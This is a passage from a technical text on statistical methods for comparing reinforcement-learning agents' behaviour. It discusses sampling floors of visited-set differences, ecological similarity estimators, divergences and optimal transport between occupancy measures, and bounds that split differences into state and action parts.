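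Real policies don't visit all their pairs equally often. Suppose a policy still has 10,000 pairs but spends 90% of its time on 1,000 of them and the other 10% on the remaining 9,000. The same calculation, done separately for the common and the rare pairs, gives these apparent differences between two runs:

| Visits in each log | All pairs equally likely | Common and rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 65.8% |
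| 10,000 | 53.8% | 60.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.3% | 62.6% |
| 500,000 | 0.0% | 0.7% |

In the right-hand column, collecting fifty times as much data barely changes the figure. By 10,000 visits both logs contain almost all the common pairs, but further visits keep adding rare pairs to each log that are missing from the other. The true difference is zero, but an analyst who saw the figure settle at around 60% might mistake it for a real difference.

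The calculation also assumes that visits are independent, but a frog in the middle of the road will still be near the middle one step later. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) study a simple process that usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a new draw from its long-run distribution. If it jumps on 10% of steps, a log of 10,000 steps contains only about 1,000 independent draws. For the policy with 10,000 equally likely pairs, this would raise the sampling floor from 54% to 95%.

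A more general guide is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting point hardly affects where the process is. Pananjady and colleagues divide the length of the log by the mixing time to get an effective sample size. In the 10% case, the mixing time is 5 to 20 steps, so 10,000 steps are equivalent to 500 to 2,000 independent ones. In games with long episodes, the effective sample size may be closer to the number of episodes than to the number of steps.

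### Comparing an agent with itself, and seeds with each other

These formulas show how large the floor can be, but no analyst knows the true visiting probabilities. It is safer to measure the floor directly by running the same saved policy twice with different random numbers and computing the set difference between the two logs. These logs should be as long as those in the real comparison. If the agents can't be run again, the analyst can randomly split each agent's episodes in half, then compare halves from the same agent with halves from different agents. Using full logs for the different agents would make the comparison unfair, because shorter logs have a higher floor.

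State-action pairs visited during training need a different baseline, because an agent can't go through its training a second time. The nearest equivalent is to train another agent with the same recipe and a new seed. The difference between the two agents' visited sets then includes both the sampling floor and variation in training itself.

Agents trained with the same recipe can differ greatly. Liu trained eight agents per task with one recipe and compared all 28 pairs of agents. For each agent, Liu listed the cell-action pairs in which the agent took the action at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits to the cell. The mean Jaccard similarity between lists was 0.557 on CartPole and 0.096 on Acrobot, which correspond to set differences of about 44% and 90%. If two Acrobot agents from different recipes differed by 90% on this measure, that would be no reason to attribute the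 difference to the recipes.

Short logs probably explain little of Liu's 44% figure for CartPole, because one agent's training record has about 97,600 steps and there are only 512 possible pairs. The eight agents also differed in skill, with test returns between 130 and the maximum of 500, so some of the 44% may reflect differences between agents that learned the task and agents that didn't. The 70% rule adds further differences, because an agent that pushes left on 71% of its visits to a cell gets an entry there, while one that does so on 69% does not.

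### How the difference changes with more data

Plotting the set difference against the amount of data shows whether the difference is still falling. A flat curve isn't enough, as the right-hand column of the last table shows, so the plot also needs a curve for each agent compared with itself. To draw the curves, the analyst adds episodes in random order, computes the difference after each addition and averages the results over many random orders.

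If two agents each visit 10,000 equally likely pairs and have 5,000 in common, their true set difference is 10,000 of the 15,000 distinct pairs they visit between them, or 66.7%.

| Visits in each log | Agent compared with itself | The two agents compared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 53.8% | 81.2% |
| 50,000 | 1.3% | 67.0% |

At 1,000 visits, the two agents are almost indistinguishable from one agent run twice. By 10,000 they clearly differ, but the size of the difference is still uncertain. Subtracting the floor from the measured percentage gives 81.2 − 53.8 = 27.4, far below the true 66.7. Comparing the measured percentage with the floor can show that a difference is more than chance, but the percentage itself is accurate only when the floor is close to zero.

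### Resampling episodes and permutation tests

An analyst can estimate how much a set difference would vary between sets of test runs by recomputing it on random selections of whole episodes. Steps within an episode depend on one another, so drawing single steps instead would make the data look more informative than they are.

The bootstrap, the usual form of resampling, draws as many episodes as the original log contains, with replacement. It works badly for visited sets because repeated episodes add no new pairs. A bootstrap sample of 100 episodes contains only about 63 different ones, so it covers fewer pairs than the original log and tends to raise the set difference. Drawing, say, half of the episodes without replacement avoids the duplicates. The resulting spread describes logs with half as many episodes, and the analyst should say so when reporting it.

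A permutation test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. For two saved policies, the analyst pools their test episodes, randomly reassigns them to two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the set difference, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the real difference is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the policies probably behave differently somewhere. When both agents started from the same list of starting states, the analyst should instead pair the episodes by starting state and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them.

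Shuffling episodes doesn't work for training logs, because early and late episodes come from different versions of the policy. It also can't show whether two recipes differ, because any two agents will differ if the logs are long enough, even two seeds of one recipe. The analyst has to shuffle whole training runs instead. A suitable statistic is the average difference between agents from different recipes minus the average difference between agents from the same recipe.

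The number of runs limits what such a test can find. With three seeds per recipe, the six agents can be divided into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 10%. Four seeds per recipe allow 35 divisions and a minimum of 2.9%. Comparing every pair of agents doesn't remove this limit. Liu's 28 comparisons come from eight agents, each of which appears in seven of them, so they provide much less information than 28 independent measurements would.

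### Estimating what the logs have missed

Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the species at two sites, because a short survey misses rare species. A classic remedy from the 1950s starts from the items that turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate says that the probability of the next visit falling on an unseen pair is about

$$\hat{M} = \frac{\text{number of pairs seen exactly once}}{N}.$$

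To estimate the chance that another visit would find a new pair, we can remove each visit in turn and check whether its pair appears anywhere else in the log. If it doesn't, that visit found a pair that all the others missed. With 10,000 equally likely pairs and 10,000 independent visits, about 3,679 pairs appear exactly once, so the estimate is 36.8%, which matches the share of pairs missing from the log.

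The Good–Turing estimate is unreliable when steps depend on one another. In the process that jumps on 10% of steps, almost every pair in the log appears several times in a row, so few appear exactly once. With 10,000 equally likely pairs and 10,000 steps, the estimate would be about 0.9%, although the log has missed around 90% of the pairs. Pananjady and colleagues prove that for processes of this kind the error need not shrink as the log grows.

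Their correction removes a window of neighbouring steps along with each visit. A visit at step i counts as a discovery if its pair never appears τ or more steps away from i. In the same example, τ = 100 gives an estimate of about 91%. The program only has to store where each pair first and last appears, so the calculation takes time proportional to the length of the log. The window should be somewhat longer than the mixing time, which an analyst usually has to guess or estimate. When the logs come from separate episodes, an analyst can instead remove one whole episode at a time and compute the share of its steps that fall on pairs no other episode contains.

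These estimates give the share of the policy's time spent on unseen pairs, which can be much smaller than the share of pairs that are unseen. For the policy with common and rare pairs, the pairs in a log of 50,000 independent visits account for 94% of the policy's time but make up fewer than half of its 10,000 pairs. Because each log misses more than half of the pairs, two such logs can differ by 62.6%.

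Chao, Chazdon and Shen (2005), in *A new statistical approach for assessing similarity of species composition*, deal with similarity directly. They describe the classic Jaccard index as notoriously sensitive to sample size, especially when there are many rare species, and argue that presence and absence alone can't support an accurate estimate. Their replacement uses frequencies. If U is the share of agent A's visits that fall on shared pairs, and V is the same share for agent B, the new index is

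$$J_{\text{freq}} = \frac{UV}{U+V-UV}.$$

In the six-pair example U and V are both 0.8, so the index is 0.64/0.96 = 0.667, twice the classic value.

Some shared pairs will be missing from one log or both. To allow for them, Chao and colleagues use the shared pairs that are rare in the other log. Their estimate of U is

$$\hat{U} = \sum_{\text{shared}} \frac{X_i}{n} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\frac{f_1}{2f_2}\sum_{\substack{\text{shared},\\ Y_i=1}} \frac{X_i}{n},$$

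where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the numbers of times that A and B visited pair i, n and m are the lengths of their logs, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of shared pairs that appear exactly once and exactly twice in B's log. The estimate of V swaps the two agents.

The correction can be large. For two runs of the policy with 10,000 equally likely pairs, at 1,000 visits each, only 9.5% of the first run's visits fall on pairs that appear in the second. About 86 shared pairs appear once in the second log and about 4 appear twice, so f₁/2f₂ is around 10. Multiplying this by the 9% of the first run's visits that fall on pairs seen once in the second log adds about 0.90 to the 0.095. The estimate of U is then close to 1, which is correct for two runs of one policy. But it depends heavily on the number of pairs that appear twice. If chance had produced two instead of four, the correction would have doubled and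 the estimate would have been well above 1, which is impossible for a share. Chao and colleagues found in simulations that the corrected indices were considerably less biased than the classic ones when the samples missed many species, but the correction does not replace longer logs.

The method also has a version for repeated surveys that record only which species were present. This version suits reinforcement learning well because an analyst can treat each episode as one survey and record which state-action pairs occurred in it, without assuming that successive steps are independent.

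One can also compare agents at equal completeness instead of equal length. Ecologists measure completeness by sample coverage, the share of all individuals that belong to species already in the sample. For an agent, this is the share of its time spent on pairs already in the log, not the share of a reference set that it has visited. An agent that wanders widely needs more steps to reach 95% sample coverage than one that repeats a short route. Chao, Thorn and Chiu developed the theory for differences between sites in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with beta diversity under a framework of Hill numbers*, and *An Introduction to iNEXT.beta3D via Examples* describes software that estimates four kinds of dissimilarity at a common sample coverage.

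*Investigating the Impact of Communication-Induced Action Space on Exploration of Unknown Environments* (2024) uses a related stopping rule for teams of agents that map an unknown area. A run ends when the agents have explored 90% of the free squares. The study computes the Jaccard similarity between each pair of agents' maps only at that point, then averages over all pairs. It therefore compares slow and fast teams after they have covered the same amount of ground.

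### When exploration visits everything

More data reduces the sampling floor, but in training logs it can also hide real differences between agents. An agent that keeps trying random actions eventually tries every state-action pair it can reach. Two such agents will have a set difference of zero even if they learn different routes, as the random wanderers on the three-by-three board did.

As agents take more steps, their visited sets often stop differing in actions before they stop differing in states. Suppose an agent with four actions takes a random one on 10% of steps and its preferred one otherwise. Each of the other three actions then has a 2.5% chance of being taken on each visit to a state. The chance that the agent has never tried a particular one of them is about 8% after 100 visits and 0.05% after 300. In states that both agents have visited hundreds of times, their sets contain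 all four actions, whichever action each agent prefers. Any remaining difference shows only that one of the agents rarely visited some states.

How quickly this happens depends on the method of exploration. Bono and colleagues trained some agents with a fixed rate of random actions and others with Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ). Q is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, and the temperature τ was 1.5. An action valued 15 points below the best one is therefore e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely to be chosen. In a game where the penalty for dying is 200 points, differences this large can appear early in training, and the agent then almost never tries the worse action again. A Boltzmann agent and one with a fixed rate of random actions could therefore visit different state-action pairs even if they ended up with the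 same policy.

If a trained agent's set hardly differs from a random agent's after the same number of steps, the sets may be saturated. If the log records which actions were exploratory, the analyst can drop them and compare only the agent's deliberate choices, though the states it reached will still partly reflect its random moves. Restricting the comparison to the last part of training also helps, but the comparison then no longer covers everything the agent learned from.

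Another remedy is to require a minimum number of visits before a pair counts. In the six-pair example, a minimum of 20 removes pairs 4 and 6 and lowers the set difference from 66.7% to 50%, so the choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of bins. A strict threshold can leave almost nothing to compare. In an early trial with two CartPole agents, Liu required an action to account for 90% of an agent's visits to a cell, and the entries that met this requirement covered only 0.41% of one agent's test steps and 6.98% of the other's.

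## Weighing pairs by how often they are visited

A visited set doesn't distinguish a state-action pair seen once from one seen a thousand times. Requiring a minimum number of visits only changes the cutoff for including a pair. Occupancy measures need no cutoff because they weight each pair by the share of time an agent spends on it. To estimate these shares from a log, an analyst divides the visits to each pair by the total number of visits, giving later steps less weight if the measure is discounted.

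The result can be much lower or higher than the set difference. In the six-pair example, the set difference is 66.7%, but moving 20% of one agent's visits to other pairs would make the two records match. In another example, two agents visit only the same two pairs. One makes 90% of its visits to the first pair and 10% to the second, and the other does the reverse. Their set difference is zero, but 80% of one agent's visits would have to move to match the other's.

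### Total variation distance

The share of visits that would have to move is the total variation distance. If P and Q are the two agents' occupancy measures, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\left|P(s,a)-Q(s,a)\right|.$$

The formula halves the sum because each moved visit is counted twice, once at the pair it leaves and once at the pair it joins. The six-pair example gives ½(0.19 + 0.01 + 0.19 + 0.01) = 0.20, and the two-pair example gives ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.80. A distance of 0.20 also means that the shares of time the two agents spend in any group of pairs differ by at most 20 percentage points.

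Total variation has a sampling floor too, but rare pairs affect it less. The policy that spends 90% of its time on 1,000 common pairs and 10% on 9,000 rare ones shows the contrast. Two logs of independent visits by this one policy would give roughly these results:

| Visits in each log | Set difference | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65.8% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 60.6% | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 62.6% | 0.14 |
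| 500,000 | 0.7% | 0.05 |

When all 10,000 pairs are equally likely, the set difference has the advantage instead. At 50,000 visits it is only 1.3%, but the total variation distance is still about 0.25 because the logs contain nearly the same pairs in different numbers. Each agent should therefore be compared with itself separately using total variation.

Weighting by time can also hide a rare difference that matters. Two Frogger agents might behave alike except that one jumps into the river on one move in a thousand. The distance between the two agents could be as low as 0.001.

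### Measures based on ratios

Other measures compare the two agents' shares by dividing one by the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{s,a}P(s,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(s,a)}{Q(s,a)}.$$

Suppose an observer sees independent visits and has to work out which of the two agents made them. If the first agent made them, the divergence is the average evidence per visit in its favour, in bits. For the 90/10 and 10/90 agents, it is 0.9 log₂ 9 − 0.1 log₂ 9, or 2.54 bits.

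The divergence depends on the order of the agents. If one agent always visits pair 1 and another splits its time equally between pairs 1 and 2, the divergence is 1 bit when the agent that always visits pair 1 comes first, and infinite when the other does. It is infinite whenever the agent that comes first visits a pair that the other never does, because a single such visit is enough to tell which agent made it. In the six-pair example, the divergence is infinite in both orders.

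A common remedy is to add a small number to every count, but the result then depends on that number. In the six-pair example, adding 1 to each count gives 1.47 bits, while adding 0.01 gives 2.80 bits. Kanervisto and colleagues chose total variation over this divergence for their binned comparison because their distributions contained so many zeros.

The chi-squared divergence squares the differences before dividing:

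$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(P(s,a)-Q(s,a)\right)^2}{Q(s,a)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence shows how well the second agent's log can substitute for the first's. An analyst can reweight the second agent's visits to estimate what the first would experience, but a few visits may then carry most of the weight. N independent visits by the second agent are only about as informative as N/(1 + χ²) visits by the first. For the 90/10 and 10/90 agents, χ² is 7.11, so a thousand visits are about as informative as 123. The divergence is infinite if the first agent visits a pair that the second never visits, and it is very sensitive to pairs that the second rarely visits. A pair that makes up 10% of the first agent's visits and 0.1% of the second's adds about 9.8 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.05 to total variation. Laidlaw and colleagues use this sensitivity to discourage agents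 from exploiting flaws in a reward.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each agent with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that one visit gives about which of two equally likely agents made it. It ranges from 0, when both agents visit every pair equally often, to 1, when they have no visited pairs in common.

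| Measure | Six-pair example | 90/10 and 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
| Set difference | 66.7% | 0% |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.20 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | 2.54 bits |
| Chi-squared | infinite | 7.11 |

When two agents share no pairs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 however similar the agents are. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is a problem when an agent learns by imitating an expert. Early in training, the learner often visits states the expert never visited, so the divergence can stay at its maximum and give almost no indication of which changes would help.

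### Distances that take account of nearness

In an example corridor of ten squares, four agents stand still, with A on square 1, B on square 2, C on square 5 and D on square 10. The total variation distance from A to each of the others is 1, although a person would say that A is more like B than like D.

Optimal transport registers how far apart the squares are. It treats one agent's visits as a pile of sand and finds the cheapest way to reshape it into the other's:

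$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{x,y}\Gamma(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

Here x and y are state-action pairs, Γ(x,y) is the share of visits moved from x to y, and d(x,y) is the distance between them. The moves must turn P exactly into Q. If d(x,y) is 1 whenever x and y differ, the result is the total variation distance. If d is the number of squares between two positions, the distances from A are 1, 4 and 9.

Maximum mean discrepancy also uses nearness. It starts from a similarity score, or kernel, such as k(x,y) = exp(−d(x,y)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy compares the average similarity within each agent's visits with the average similarity between the two agents' visits:

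$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where x and x′ are independent visits by the first agent, and y and y′ are independent visits by the second.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Optimal transport | 1 | 4 | 9 |
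| Maximum mean discrepancy, σ = 1 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, σ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

The last two rows show how maximum mean discrepancy can fail. With a narrow kernel, everything more than a few squares apart counts as equally different. With a very wide kernel, all distances shrink towards zero and become hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

Optimal transport depends just as heavily on the choice of d. Two squares on either side of a wall are close on a map but may be twenty moves apart. Zhu and colleagues recommend using a distance that reflects the task where one exists, and warn that quantities in different units need rescaling so that none dominates. Recording a robot's position in millimetres instead of metres would multiply the position's contribution to the distance by a thousand. The analyst also has to decide how to measure the distance between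 two actions and how to weigh it against the distance between states. Even a small distance can matter, since an agent that walks along the edge of a cliff is very close to one that walks just over it.

The calculation can also be slow. According to Zhu and colleagues, the time for an exact solution grows roughly with the cube of the number of visits, so twice as many visits take more than eight times as long. A faster approximation, which uses Sinkhorn iterations, spreads the moved visits over several destinations. It generally gives a nonzero result even for two identical measures, so the usual correction subtracts half the result of comparing each measure with itself.

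*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) uses a fast approximation of maximum mean discrepancy to find varied ways of controlling simulated robots. The method turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers by taking cosines of random combinations of its values. It then averages these lists over an agent's rollouts, giving less weight to later steps. The straight-line distance between two agents' averages approximates the maximum mean discrepancy between their occupancy measures. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the probability of an error above any given size falls exponentially as the numbers of rollouts and cosines grow. Because each agent needs only one stored list, an analyst can compare thousands of agents with little computation.

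Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested their method on six tasks against five alternatives. One score measured how well each method filled a set of hand-designed categories, such as patterns of foot contact, with high-return agents. Their method had the highest average score in all six tasks, even against an alternative that used the same categories in its search, but each average came from only three seeds. In the HalfCheetah task, their method found many agents that slid forward slowly with slightly different joint movements. These agents were far apart in the state-action pairs they visited but earned little reward. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also note that very random environments may require many rollouts, and that they kept the kernel width fixed.

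### Training a classifier to tell agents apart

All these measures need either counts for each pair or a distance between pairs. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can estimate overlap without either:

1. Take equal numbers of visits from the two agents and label each with the agent that made it.
2. Set some whole episodes aside and train the classifier on the rest.
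3. Use some of the episodes set aside to decide when to stop training.
4. Measure accuracy on the remaining episodes, which have played no part so far.
5. Compute the overlap as 2 × (1 − accuracy).

If the agents are indistinguishable, the classifier is right half the time and the overlap is 1. If it is always right, the overlap is 0. An ideal classifier would name whichever agent visits the pair more often, so its accuracy would be

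$$\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\max\left(P(s,a),Q(s,a)\right)=\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

The overlap score is then exactly 1 − TV. In the six-pair example, the best possible accuracy is 60% and the overlap is 0.8. For the 90/10 and 10/90 agents, the best possible accuracy is 90% and the overlap is 0.2.

A real classifier may miss differences, which makes the agents look too similar. Splitting the data by single steps can make them look too different, because neighbouring frames of one episode end up in both the training and the test data, and the classifier can recognise the episode instead of the agent. A clock or a score on the screen can also reveal which agent is playing, even if the agents don't differ in any behaviour the analyst cares about.

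Seita, Gopal and colleagues (2021) introduced this overlap score in *DCUR*, a study of how one agent can learn from another's records. They trained a teacher for a million steps on each of four simulated robot tasks and stored all its experience in a log. Students then learned from that log, under different rules for which parts were available at each stage. After each of the students' 250 training epochs, they collected up to 50,000 states from the current student and as many from the part of the log then available, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

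Overlap generally predicted the students' performance well, and its curves over training resembled their learning curves. This correlation doesn't show that more overlap makes a student better, since a student that learns to walk will naturally reach the states of a teacher that walks. The students also ran without exploration noise, while the teacher's log came from its training, so even a perfect copy of the finished teacher might not score 1. The classifier took only states as input, and Seita and colleagues left the overlap of state-action pairs to future work. Adding actions to the input would let the classifier distinguish an agent that circles a track clockwise from one that circles it counterclockwise, which it can't do from states alone.

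Comparing many agents this way takes a lot of computation, because a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. Kanervisto and colleagues reduced the work in one of their baselines by training one classifier per agent to separate its states from those of all the other agents.

### Summarising each agent by the states it visits

The main method of Kanervisto and colleagues, which shifts the centres in a shared mixture of clusters towards the states an agent visited, gives each agent a fixed-length summary. The distance between agents i and j is

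$$d(i,j)=\tfrac12\sum_k w_k\,(\hat\mu_{i,k}-\hat\mu_{j,k})^{\!\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(\hat\mu_{i,k}-\hat\mu_{j,k}),$$

where w_k is the share of all states in cluster k, Σ_k is the cluster's spread and the μ̂ terms are the two agents' centres. In words, it is the squared gap between the centres, measured relative to the width of the cluster and added up over clusters. It is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two adapted mixtures, and stays finite because bell-shaped clusters never quite fall to zero.

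The experiments covered five control tasks, with three agents trained on each task and 100 versions of each agent saved during training. Distances between versions were measured using 10 to 100 episodes from each. With few episodes, summaries with 64 clusters gave more stable results than the classifiers or a single bell-shaped cluster per agent. Dividing each variable into ten bins worked about as well in small tasks but needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory for a walking robot with 24 variables.

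One of their tests checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in return. That is a reasonable way to check that a measure detects something, but a measure could pass this test and still miss differences between agents with equal returns.

The researchers compared about 30,000 policies from four training algorithms. Two of the algorithms, which mutate and select agents, covered a wide range of behaviour. PPO, which limits how much the policy changes at each update, left narrow trails on the more complex tasks, while A2C, which has no such limit, left scattered clouds. These patterns fit how the algorithms work, which suggests that the summaries capture real changes in behaviour.

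However, the summary records where an agent's states lie within each cluster but not how much time the agent spends there. Suppose two agents split their time 90/10 and 10/90 between two places, and each place forms its own tight cluster. Both agents have the same average position within each cluster, so the centres don't move and the distance between their summaries is zero, although their total variation distance is 0.80. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the method could also adapt the cluster weights, which would fix this.

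In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) fit a separate mixture to each agent's states, so the mixture's weights reflect where the agent spends its time. They generated 50,000 random policies for each of three control tasks and kept the 5% with the highest scores. The score is the sum of how widely a policy's visits spread and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average of the whole population. Because that average includes the policy itself, the divergence can't exceed log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

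This selection kept rare, high-scoring policies that selecting by differences in actions often threw away. Fraschini and colleagues then trained networks to compress the selected policies into a few numbers. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, searching among policies compressed by matching visits could compete with standard training algorithms, while the version that matched actions failed. On the two simpler tasks, the versions performed similarly.

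Any summary built from visits changes when the same agent starts in a different state. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) keeps each policy fixed and changes the states on which it runs, to test whether a summary identifies the agent's rule for choosing actions or only the states it tends to visit.

### Learning as a path through occupancy measures

Each update changes an agent's policy and therefore its occupancy measure. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) treats these measures as points on a path and uses optimal transport to compute the distances between successive points. Its "effort of sequential learning" is the length of the path divided by the direct distance from the first policy to the last. Its "optimal movement ratio" is the share of the path's length that comes from updates that bring the agent closer to the last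 policy.

Suppose an agent's policy starts at position 0 on a line, moves to 3, goes back to 1 and ends at 4. The path has length 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, twice the direct distance of 4, so the effort is 2. The first and third moves bring the agent closer to its last policy, so the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

On a five-by-five grid with frequent rewards, averages over 40 runs were as follows:

| Algorithm | Updates until convergence | Effort | Movement ratio |
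|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, always exploring at random | 672 | 6.3 | 0.61 |
| SAC | 1,480 | 9.3 | 0.58 |
| DQN | 226 | 12.4 | 0.54 |
| PSRL | 34 | 23.2 | 0.52 |
| UCRL2 | 61 | 47.2 | 0.49 |

UCRL2 needed fewer than a tenth as many updates as the random explorer, but its policy's path was more than seven times as long relative to the direct distance. Counting updates alone would miss this difference. The path can't replace a record of training visits, because it reflects what each version of the policy would do. The random explorer, for example, tries everything during training, yet its learned policy changes slowly and fairly directly. Effort rose when rewards were rarer or the grid was larger, as expected of a measure of difficulty.

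The study has two weaknesses. First, both measures assume that the last policy is the best one, but when the grid's moves were partly random, DQN reached the best policy in only 24% of runs and UCRL2 in 32%. Second, if rollouts vary by chance, the sampling floor adds to the path's length at every update. Nkhumise and colleagues prove a limit on the expected error in this length, and the limit grows in proportion to the number of updates. On Mountain Car, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, two algorithms had efforts of 1,619 and 1,881 after more than 22,000 updates. Their movement ratios were about 0.5, which random jitter would also give, so noise may account for part of those lengths.

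### What the distance implies about return

Total variation comes with a guarantee about reward. Let J be the normalised return, which is the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. It equals the sum of each pair's reward times its occupancy, so the difference between two agents is

$$J_A-J_B=\sum_{s,a}\left(P(s,a)-Q(s,a)\right)R(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\left(P(s,a)-Q(s,a)\right)\left(R(s,a)-c\right).$$

Subtracting a constant c from every reward changes nothing, because both sets of shares add up to one. If c is halfway between the lowest and the highest reward, no term R(s,a) − c is larger in size than half the reward range. The absolute differences between the shares add up to twice the total variation distance. Therefore

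$$\left|J_A-J_B\right|\le\left(R_{\max}-R_{\min}\right)\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agents in the six-pair example can differ by at most 0.20 in normalised return. The set difference gives no such bound. The 90/10 and 10/90 agents have a set difference of zero, but their normalised returns can differ by up to 0.8. This happens when the first pair earns 1 and the second earns 0, which gives returns of 0.9 and 0.1.

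The guarantee can be weak in practice. Converting to ordinary discounted returns means dividing by 1 − γ, which multiplies the limit by 100 when γ is 0.99. A wide reward range also weakens the guarantee. With the 10,000-point penalty for dying in the river, a total variation distance of 0.001 still allows a difference of at least 10 points in normalised return. The guarantee also requires the occupancy measures to include the time after an episode ends, as a state with zero reward. A comparison of behaviour should normally leave that time out and rescale, but the guarantee then limits only the difference in average reward per weighted step.

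Optimal transport gives a similar limit when nearby pairs have similar rewards. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, normalised returns differ by at most L times the transport distance. Nkhumise and colleagues use the unnormalised form of this result. In the corridor, agents A and B share no pairs, so the total variation limit on the difference in their normalised returns is the whole reward range. If the reward changes by at most 0.1 per square, optimal transport limits the difference to 0.1. Near the edge of a cliff, L would be very large, so the limit would be of little use.

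The converse does not hold, because agents with equal returns can be far apart. If both pairs earn 1, the 90/10 and 10/90 agents both have a normalised return of 1, but their total variation distance is still 0.80. On the three-by-three board, the right-first and down-first agents each spend 34.39% of their discounted time on pairs that the other never visits and the rest on the goal square, so their distance is 0.3439. Since rewards range from −1 to 9, their normalised returns could differ by as much as 3.44, but both are 0.3851.

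## Separating where agents go from what they do there

The right-first and down-first agents have no state-action pairs in common, but a single different choice in the top left square could explain the whole difference. Two other agents could also have no pairs in common because they visit the same states but act differently in each one. Comparing pairs gives the same result in both cases, so an analyst has to measure differences in the states visited separately from differences in the actions taken there.

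### Splitting the distance in two

Occupancy combines the share of time spent in a state, d(s), with the probability of the action there:

$$\mu(s,a)=d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Let agents A and B have occupancy measures P and Q. In a study of how well one policy can imitate another, Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, split the difference between P and Q by adding and subtracting the same term:

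$$P(s,a)-Q(s,a)=\left[d_A(s)-d_B(s)\right]\pi_A(a\mid s)+d_B(s)\left[\pi_A(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\right].$$

Taking absolute values, adding them up over all pairs and halving the result gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le \mathrm{TV}(d_A,d_B)+\sum_s d_B(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\left(\pi_A(\cdot\mid s),\pi_B(\cdot\mid s)\right).$$

The total distance is therefore at most the sum of a state part and an action part. The state part compares how the agents divide their time between states. The action part compares their action probabilities in each state, averaged over the states agent B visits.

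The 90/10 and 10/90 agents visit the same two pairs in opposite proportions, so the total variation distance between them is 0.80. If the pairs are two actions in one state, the state part is 0 and the action part is 0.80. If they are the same action in two states, the state part is 0.80 and the action part is 0.

On the three-by-three board, each agent spends a quarter of its steps in each of four squares, and the two agents share only the top left square, so the state part is 0.75. If the policies differ only in the top left, the action part is 0.25, and the two parts add up to the total distance of 1. But if the right-first agent would choose differently in every square on the down-first route, the action part would be 1 and the sum 1.75, although the total distance can't exceed 1. An analyst should therefore report the two parts side by side, not as percentages of the total.

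### How small action differences build up

A small difference in how agents act can produce a large difference in which states they visit. Suppose a careful agent always stays in a corridor, while a careless one has a 1% chance at each step of leaving through a side door for good. Their action probabilities differ by only 0.01 in each corridor state. But the probability that the careless agent has left within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and after 500 steps it has almost certainly left.

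Xu and colleagues prove a limit on this effect:

$$\mathrm{TV}(d_A,d_B)\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_B(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\left(\pi_A(\cdot\mid s),\pi_B(\cdot\mid s)\right).$$

With γ = 0.99, the state part can be up to 99 times the action part. In the corridor, the careless agent spends 49.7% of its discounted time outside, so the state part is 0.497. If B is the careful agent, the action part is 0.01 and the limit is 0.99, about twice the true value. If B is the careless agent, and the two would act alike outside the corridor, the action part is 0.005 and the limit is 0.497, which is exact. Computing the action part with each agent as B is worthwhile because the two results can differ a lot. With a shorter horizon, γ = 0.9, the state part falls to 0.083 because later steps count for less.

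One early decision can have the same effect. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent chooses once between two states and stays in the chosen one forever. An expert picks the better state with probability 0.90, and an imitator with probability 0.85. With γ = 0.99, the first step accounts for only 1% of discounted time, so the action part is 0.0005 and the state part is 0.0495. The imitator's discounted return is 69.3, compared with 79.2 for the expert.

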